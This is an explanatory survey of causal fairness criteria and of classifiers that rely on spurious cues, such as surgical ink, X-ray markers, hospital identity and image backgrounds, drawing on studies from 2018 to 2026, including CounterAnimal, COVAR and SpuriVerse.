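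Suppose, with invented numbers, that one department admits 60 per cent of its applicants and another 20 per cent, without regard to sex. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the easier department, and of 100 women, 20 do. The university then admits 52 men and 28 women. The gap violates parity, and it arises entirely along the path

sex → department → admission.

Kilbertus and colleagues call department a resolving variable if one accepts how sex influences it. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some path from S reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. One might call department resolving and find no discrimination if women freely chose the harder department, but if advisers steered them there, one might not, and the whole gap would count as discrimination. The admission figures are the same either way. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual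 fairness implies parity in this example if there is no confounding, so the gap would violate counterfactual fairness in both cases. Kusner and colleagues allow for variants of counterfactual fairness that exempt chosen paths.

Treating every path as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it is what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic's viewpoint. Their "benevolent" alternative allows every path except those that pass through a proxy. A proxy is something S influences that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as a person's name. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to another value wouldn't change the distribution of its predictions:

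P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)).

Deleting the proxy may not achieve this. Suppose interviewers score applicants with foreign-sounding names three points lower, and an employer uses the interview score. Removing names from the data leaves the penalty in the scores, whereas an employer who knows the names can add the three points back. Any other influence of ethnicity on the score remains, which is acceptable under the benevolent viewpoint but not under the skeptic's.

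Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone can't, in general, determine whether there is unresolved discrimination, even after the resolving variables have been specified. Two different graphs can generate the same joint distribution of S, X, Y and the best prediction, with unresolved discrimination in only one of them. At least one of the graphs must violate faithfulness, but they argue that a designed predictor can easily violate it.

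### Is race or sex like snow?

The comparison with snow works when S distorts only the features or the label. For example, race makes car colour a misleading sign of aggressive driving, and the language of a radiology report affects how accurately a program labels the X-ray. Removing these influences brings predictions closer to the truth, as ignoring snow does.

The comparison with snow fails when a group difference is real and relevant to the task. Ageing, unlike snow, affects the right answer because it raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. A classifier forced to ignore age would diagnose patients less accurately, harming them.

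The hardest cases are differences that are real but result from injustice. Silva describes a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because the local community is prejudiced. A prediction that takes this prejudice into account is accurate for as long as the prejudice lasts. Kusner and colleagues would still not base the loan decision on it, because that would penalise people for something outside their control. Silva takes seriously the objection that a failed loan can leave the borrower in debt. He answers that institutions could carry more of the risk, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

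Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a difference would still exist in an unbiased setting where the classifier might be used. That question helps with a faulty labelling program, which developers can replace. It doesn't settle the loan case, because people disagree about whether an unbiased setting is the world without labelling errors or the world without prejudice. This disagreement often doesn't arise in medicine, because patients usually benefit from an accurate prediction, whatever caused their illness, while an accurate prediction may harm a loan applicant.

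American law has used both kinds of test. Del Barrio and colleagues trace an early form of parity to the four-fifths rule, which California's Fair Employment Practice Commission adopted in 1971 and which compares employers' selection rates across groups. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death penalty case that Anthis and Veitch discuss, the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes was not enough and asked for evidence that race had affected the decision.

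Once people agree on a causal graph's arrows and on which influences of S are acceptable, the graph can show which independence condition follows. New evidence, such as a second test for patients whose diagnosis is in doubt, can resolve factual disagreements about the arrows. Until then, as Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception*, two people with different causal models can reach different conclusions about how far a fairness criterion is violated. Which attributes to protect, which influences to accept and who should bear the harm from errors are moral questions. Interviews with Berkeley applicants might have revealed whether anyone steered women towards the competitive departments, but not whether the university owed those women compensation.

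## Where have background cues driven classifiers outside constructed experiments?

Classifiers have relied on surgical ink around skin lesions and on printed letters in chest X-rays, although nobody planted either cue. Researchers established this by changing only the cue in each image. The evidence is weaker for wildlife photographs and satellite images, where classifiers made extra errors that could have several causes. The most popular example, an army tank detector that learned to detect the weather instead, probably never happened. The main studies date from 2018 to 2022 and tested networks much weaker than today's, so they show how such cues get into ordinary data but don't measure how often current models use them.

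### Heat maps, accuracy drops and edits

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's score, but it doesn't show which property of those parts matters. If the map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the classifier may be responding to a printed letter, the darkness of the border or how the patient stood. The map also depends on the method that produced it, as LIME's explanations depended on how it filled in hidden patches.

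A classifier's accuracy may drop at a new site because it relied on the backgrounds at familiar sites. But the two sets of images also differ in other ways, and a classifier that ignored backgrounds could show the same drop if the new cameras took blurrier pictures that made the animals harder to make out. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on backgrounds either, because the new site may contain the same background cues.

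Researchers can edit an image so that only S changes, then compare the classifier's scores on the two versions. This estimates f(X(s)) − f(X(s′)), the difference that counterfactual invariance requires to be zero. The animal, the camera and the correct answer are the same in both versions, so none of them can explain a change in the score, which is why only an edit isolates the cue. Because any alteration might affect a network's output, researchers also need to make equally large changes elsewhere in the image and compare the effects.

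| Case | Nuisance variable (S) | What links S with the label | Heat map | Drop at a new site | Edit of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Surgical ink | Probably doctors, who mark suspicious lesions | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Covid-19 X-rays | Printed markers, patient's position | Selection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Hospital | Confounding, and different labelling rules | Only for a network that identified hospitals | Yes | No |
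| Wildlife photographs | Camera site | Confounding | No | Yes | No |
| Satellite images | Blue tint | No measured link | No | Not tested, but more errors on tinted images | No |

### Ink on skin lesions

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that already had European approval as a medical device. The network had learned to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from more than 120,000 close-up photographs. The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without violet marks from a surgical pen. They also cropped the pictures so that only the lesion remained. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

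| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles called melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms on the same lesions, so the lesions can't account for the increase. Heat maps also highlighted the blue marks. The AUC, here the chance that the network scores a random melanoma above a random mole, fell much less, so the ink seems to have raised most scores without changing their order much. A stricter threshold would remove many of the false alarms if every picture had ink, but it wouldn't help a clinic where only some pictures do.

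Cropping is a less precise test than adding ink, because it also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill the picture. The network produced fewer false alarms on cropped pictures than even on the ink-free ones, so either something else around the lesions had caused some of the errors or the closer view helped.

Surgeons mark lesions they intend to remove, and they are more likely to remove suspicious ones. The lesion's appearance would then influence the ink directly, as it influenced the drawn scales in the example from Reimers and colleagues, so the link is neither confounding nor selection. The 2019 study suggests that ink was common in the melanoma pictures used for training, but it doesn't report a count. Blue and grey areas within a lesion are also a recognised sign of melanoma, so the network might have reacted to violet ink even if none of its training pictures contained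 any. The edit shows that the network responded to the ink, but it doesn't show why.

### Markers on Covid-19 X-rays

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, often taking the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical training set with 408 positive images, which others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital.

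Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore coincided with the label. This is selection, as complete as in the wolf and husky photographs, although here it resulted from convenience.

The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. To check other explanations, DeGrave and colleagues tested simpler models, which had the same problem. The original networks also still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 in it.

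To see what the networks were using, the researchers drew heat maps by a method called expected gradients. It gives pixel i of an image x the value

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ],

where f is the network's score, x′ is a random negative image from the training set and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In words, the method blends the two images in varying proportions, measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel in each blend, and multiplies by how much the pixel differs between them. For a linear classifier, the result is the pixel's weight times its difference from the average negative image.

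The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right. The style of these markers differed between the collections.

The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the network's probability of Covid-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

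As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score more than swapping the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. Only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

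These figures come from individual images. They show that the networks responded to markers and position, but they don't measure how much of the overall accuracy depended on either.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The generated images differed from the originals in the lungs, but also in the markers and borders, and the classifiers usually changed their answers to match. Because the signs of disease and the accidental cues changed together, these images can't show which of them changed the classifiers' answers. They are useful for finding features to edit one at a time.

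A classifier can also remain accurate at a new hospital while relying on a shortcut. In both the American and the Spanish images, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back. If either is associated with Covid-19 in both places, a classifier can use it without losing accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They inferred this from the half that disappeared and from cues that could explain part of the rest, and did not measure it directly.

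Taking all the images from one region didn't solve the problem. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate collections, made at different times and partly in different hospitals. Networks trained on them did well on similar images and badly on the other dataset.

Researchers can also test the data for shortcuts before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative images. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of the three came from the same Spanish project as DeGrave and colleagues' positive images, but the results don't conflict, because images can match in sharpness and contrast and still differ in their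 markers. A difference in the data also doesn't prove that a particular model uses it.

Shortcut learning remained a problem after the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names it as a major reason so few of the Covid-era models were fit for clinical use, and warns that adding data doesn't necessarily help. The paper presents software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for people to review before training.

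### Hospitals and pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied X-rays from three American hospital systems. The records showed pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. The hospital is a common cause of the way an image looks and of how often the label is positive:

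appearance of the image ← hospital → recorded pneumonia

The gap in the records is partly real, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use when inpatients are too ill to go to the radiology department. It also reflects labelling, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that learns to recognise the hospital reproduces this difference in labelling and therefore scores higher on a test with labels from the same hospitals.

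A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, compared with 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 overstates how well the network detects pneumonia, since it scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. The combined score can exceed both separate scores because, in roughly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861.

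The drop in Indiana therefore came mostly from an inflated score at the hospitals that supplied the training data. Networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH data alone scored lower in Indiana than the network trained on both, at 0.756 and 0.725, so there is no sign that combining the data hurt performance there.

To test whether the network used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues varied the link between hospital and pneumonia label. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent.

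| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the networks did on images from the two hospitals combined, but the advantage disappeared in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance alone, because the researchers controlled the association. It is less certain whether the skewed training made the networks worse in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest scores there overlap.

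The experiment shows that the shortcut came from the hospital, but not what in the image revealed the hospital. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Removing any single cue, such as the tokens, would therefore have left S in the image.

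Using one hospital's data wouldn't have removed the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

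### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Camera traps, which take a picture when an animal's heat or movement triggers them, provide the nearest real counterpart to wolves in snow. A fixed camera records almost the same background every time, and each site has its own mix of species, so the site is a common cause of background and label, like the habitat in the wolf example.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify the animals in pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites in the same region.

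| Input | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. A shortage of pictures from each site probably doesn't explain it either, because with cropped images, accuracy at new sites was 83.0 per cent using half of the available training pictures and 83.4 per cent using all of them.

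Cropping roughly halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, as expected if the network had relied on the background. But cropping also enlarged the animals, which could also have helped, and errors still more than doubled at new sites. A crop keeps a little of the background and all the effects of lighting, camera type and viewing angle. Some of the mistakes that Beery and colleagues show have little to do with scenery. The network classified one bobcat as a domestic cat and another, in an unusual pose, as a raccoon.

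Networks that only had to find the animals, not name them, lost much less at the new sites, falling from about 77 to 71 on a standard 100-point score. This is evidence against the idea that pictures from those sites were simply harder. But the study did not test the same animal pasted onto two backgrounds, so it shows that recognition depended on the site, but not how much of this was due to the background.

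The paper also shows a commercial tagging service recognising cows in a pasture but not on a beach. This comparison uses only three photographs, which show different cows. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the camera-trap images, along with photographs from the Serengeti, to test a model designed to recognise wildlife across regions.

### Blue-tinted satellite images

The blue tint in some EuroSAT images comes from unusual atmospheric conditions, and it stands out when software converts the satellite's 13 bands of light into ordinary colours. Risser and colleagues found that the tint mattered by estimating how strongly each training image had influenced a network. Seven of the 25 most influential images were tinted, when fewer than one would be expected from the proportion of tinted images in the training set.

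They then trained three kinds of network, ten times each, to tell rivers from highways. Only 123 of the 3,750 training images and 63 of the 1,250 test images were tinted. All three kinds made considerably more errors on the tinted images.

This failure is real, but it may not come from a shortcut. Risser and colleagues don't report whether the tint was more common among rivers than highways, so the tint may only distort the images, like the snow in the brightness example. The training data may also have included too few tinted images for the network to learn them quickly. In one run, its performance on tinted test images kept improving long after the usual point for stopping training. Adding the tint to clear pictures of highways would show whether it makes the network classify them as rivers.

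### Did a tank detector learn the weather?

In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It passed every test on the original photographs but failed on new ones. The original pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects versions of the tank story from the early 1990s onwards and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict one another, with the tanks in sunshine in some and under cloud in others. Elsewhere the network learned the angle of the shadows or a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed, or it was supposed to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the story in a 1992 paper that, as *Detecting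 Tanks* points out, calls it a "legend" and gives no source. He tells it in nearly the same words in his book of the same year, but without calling it a legend.

In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention such a failure. Kanal recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The essay adds that the project's image processing removed differences in overall brightness, which would have made sunshine hard to learn as a cue.

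The tank story may have started with a question from the audience at a talk. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. At the end, he stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, and suggested that this was what the network had learned.

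In his email, Fredkin recalls an objection raised from the audience decades earlier, and he doesn't mention anyone testing the idea. No known record supports the claim that a tank detector failed in this way. The classified reports leave a small gap in the evidence, but the published account of the project gives no reason to think they describe such a failure.

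## Do large vision-language models still rely on backgrounds?

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, usually taken from the web. In tests published between 2024 and 2026, most of these models did worse when an object appeared against an unusual background. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in performance the background causes, because photographs with unusual backgrounds tend to be harder in other ways. Even the tests from 2026 mostly used models released in earlier years, so they don't show how the strongest current models behave.

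### Why large web collections don't remove the link

The wolf and husky classifier was trained on 20 photographs, each with one of two labels. Most of these tests use CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images. Some later versions were trained on billions. CLIP has no fixed list of labels. One network turns an image into a list of numbers v, and another turns a caption into a list u of the same length. Training makes u and v similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't.

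To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption for each class c, such as "a photo of a wolf", and picks the class whose caption matches best:

Ŷ = the class c with the largest value of (v · u_c) / (‖v‖ ‖u_c‖).

This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how backgrounds affect the way a model matches images with captions. A caption usually names the animal but not its surroundings. If most pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" also show land, the model can learn to match that caption with land instead of with the bird's features. It may then match a waterbird standing on land with the landbird caption.

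Collecting more pictures from the web doesn't remove the association between animal and background, because habitat still influences both and people still choose what to photograph and post. A larger sample does contain more exceptions, such as polar bears in zoos, which the model can classify more accurately if it learns the animal's anatomy. But as in the example with 1,000 photographs, the background remains useful whenever the model can't reliably identify the animal from its anatomy.

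Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove that a simplified CLIP with two classes can learn this shortcut. In their model, each image and its caption come from two hidden numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, and the background nearly always matches the animal in training. Suppose the animal's number is on average 1 unit from zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and the background's is on average 2 units from zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a large training set, their formulas give an accuracy of at least 98 per cent when the background matches the animal and at most 34 per cent when it doesn't.

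Wang and colleagues tested whether captions that also describe the background make CLIP models less reliant on it. They trained the models further on pictures of nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80 per cent of the training images. The models were no more robust to new colours than models with ordinary supervised training, whether or not the captions named the colour.

### CounterAnimal

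Wang and colleagues also built CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs from iNaturalist, where people share wildlife sightings. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal, they put photographs with the background on which the model did best in an "easy" group and those with the background on which it did worst in a "hard" group. They kept only animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between the two groups. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

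The paper describes the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, but the final choice depended on the model's accuracy, not on a count of how often each occurs. For polar bears, the common background is also the easy one. Choosing from 1,000 possible names, the model recognised 97.6 per cent of the bears on snow and 70.9 per cent on grass.

The table shows some of the 2024 results. In the model names, ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into square patches. The letters after it show the network's size, from B (the smallest here) through L and H to bigG, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.

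| Model tested in 2024 | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
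| Ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

All 21 CLIP models were less accurate on the hard photographs. The drop was largest for the model used to choose the photographs. This is expected, because choosing the backgrounds on which that model did best and worst builds some of its chance errors into the gap. The other models' drops show that the hard photographs are harder for CLIP models in general, but they don't show why.

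Wang and colleagues also tested 15 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy fell by 7.7 to 20.3 points. They conclude that these classifiers are more robust than CLIP to the cues in CounterAnimal. But the comparison isn't neutral, because the researchers deliberately chose photographs that were difficult for a CLIP model.

### How much of the gap comes from the background?

Flamingos are an example of this difficulty. Their easy background is water and their hard one is sky, but a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its pose changes along with the background.

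Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested whether the gap would disappear without the backgrounds. They cut out each animal, put it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the picture. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, the gap between the two groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background can't explain the remaining gap, so they infer that the hard photographs would be roughly 8 to 10 points harder regardless of background.

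On these figures, removing the background closed 43 per cent of the gap. This may overstate the background's influence, because enlarging the animals also reduces differences in how far away they were. The researchers had used the correct answer to help select each cut-out, but selecting it without the answer left a similar gap of 8.8 points. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole picture and a map of the pixels to focus on. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weaker evidence because the model could still use the background.

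Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reach a lower estimate with a different method. It sorts the patches of a picture into groups with similar content, hides one group at a time from the model and measures how much the picture's match with the predicted caption drops. The method counts a wrong answer as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly in the background.

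They applied it to a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, which misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3 per cent of those on hard ones, or 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of all the photographs in each group. They therefore account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points separating the two error rates. In most of the other errors, the model confused two similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

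This method probably understates the background's influence. Suppose a model gives two kinds of bear similar scores for a photo of a polar bear. With snow in the background it answers "polar bear", and without snow it picks the wrong bear. The patches showing the bear may still matter most for that wrong answer, so the method would count it as a confusion between similar animals, even though a different background would have corrected it.

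### Putting the same object on different backgrounds

CounterAnimal compares different animals in different places. A more direct test, as with the ink and X-ray markers, keeps the object and changes its surroundings. Agarwal and colleagues did this in COVAR, a benchmark released in November 2025. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including swans, airships and locomotives, and used an image editor to place each object on 20 backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens, producing 33,000 pictures.

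CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs, though three classes showed little or no decline and three lost more than 50 points. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) reports that people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 on average for how well they preserved the object. A model may still react to traces of editing that people don't notice, and in a comparison of edited and unedited pictures that reaction would be counted as an effect of the background.

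COVAR also includes versions in which the object is smaller. For a ViT-B/16 model trained on DataComp-1B, shrinking the object cut accuracy from 55.7 to 27.2 per cent, and the share of its errors driven by the background rose from 14.2 to 30.5 per cent.

A benchmark from November 2026 largely avoids the problem of comparing edited with unedited pictures. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and pasted other objects onto the resulting 1,137 backgrounds. Some pairings were close, such as a bird on a background from another bird's photograph, and others were remote, such as a bird on a background that had contained a television. To measure the distance between classes i and j, they used

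D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

where u_i is here the list of weights with which a trained classifier recognises class i. They put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most remote pairings. Every picture in this comparison contained a pasted object, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The result held after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position, but distances based on the meanings of words gave different curves. Natural backgrounds were the main source of interference, while some backgrounds, more often ones connected with people, made objects easier to recognise as the distance grew.

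The backgrounds alone also carried information. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The test is recent, but the six models include old designs such as ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B/16.

### Do larger models rely on backgrounds less?

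Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected cues inside CLIP. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite CLIP's internal description of an image as a sum of a few components, many of which correspond to something recognisable. For component j with strength a_j, they estimated its contribution to the match y between image and caption as

R_j ≈ a_j · ∂y/∂a_j,

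which approximates how far the match would fall if the component were zero. They then looked for images outside a class that matched its caption strongly because one component contributed far more than it normally did for that class.

This revealed more than 220 failures of four kinds: ambiguous words (a "crane" can be a bird or a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and spurious visual cues. Across four sizes of CLIP, the larger models were consistently better at distinguishing true members of a class from these misleading images. They were also better at distinguishing true members from unrelated images, so some of the improvement may reflect better recognition in general.

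The same study found that a classifier trained on CLIP's image descriptions is more vulnerable to spurious cues than CLIP with text captions. In one case, the researchers trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma using a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. The classifier learned to treat a reddish background as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When they added red to the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. Adapting a web-trained model to a small dataset can therefore introduce a new shortcut from that dataset.

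Larger models also lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal in 2024. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Scale helped less on COVAR, where going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14 with the same training data raised accuracy on varied backgrounds from 59.7 to 61.6 per cent, but background-driven errors stayed at 6.8 per cent of all pictures.

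The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), found that larger models were not reliably better when two cues misled at once. It tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). One of its tests, UrbanCars, shows a city or country car on a city or country background, with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. Each model's score is its accuracy on whichever of the eight combinations it handles worst. The rank correlation between this score and model size was 0.05, compared with 0.68 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

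In comparisons that varied only the size of the network, larger models on average gained 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars losses were not consistent, as the larger model scored higher in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor guide to UrbanCars accuracy. Two models that scored about 83 per cent on ImageNet scored 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars.

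A model can score low on UrbanCars for reasons other than the background. One that called most cars "country" in every setting would also do badly in its worst group. The test therefore shows that large models can still perform unevenly across groups, but it doesn't separate reliance on either cue from other causes of error.

The quality of the training data mattered in both studies. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7 per cent on UrbanCars, against 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. On CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 models dropped 9.4 points when trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B. The findings on quantity differed. Wang and colleagues found that more data alone didn't reliably help, whereas Sarridis and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.41 between the amount of data and the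 UrbanCars score.

### Models that answer questions about images

Models such as GPT-4o connect an image network to a language model, so they can answer questions in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for them from GPT-4o's own mistakes:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which errors came from a spurious correlation. It proposed 1,717, of which human reviewers accepted 194.
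3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it.
4. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

SpuriVerse covers 124 kinds of spurious correlation. For each kind, it has one original question and ten more that use generated pictures containing the spurious cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. The researchers tested 15 models on it in 2025.

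| Model (2025 results) | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.1 per cent is the best score by a closed model on the 124 original questions. Two open models scored slightly higher, at 37.9 per cent. Every model did worse than random guessing, partly because the researchers selected only questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, and models with similar training are likely to give the same wrong answers. GPT-4o tied for last place on the original questions but came third on the generated pictures.

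For the same reason, SpuriVerse can't measure how often such errors occur. The 194 accepted cases are 1.7 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, but this figure isn't an estimate of their frequency, because GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed many. Backgrounds are only a small part of the test. In 70 per cent of the cases, the misleading cue was an object that dominates the picture or one that often appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who is walking. The remaining 30 per cent includes background cases, such as judging that a person is wet because they are near a lake, and three other categories.

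Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on the generated pictures, holding back about a fifth of the 124 kinds of correlation for testing. Accuracy on the original questions for those unseen kinds rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent. The researchers suggest the model had learned to consider the whole scene. It might also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That would raise accuracy on questions chosen for having a tempting wrong answer and lower it on ordinary ones.

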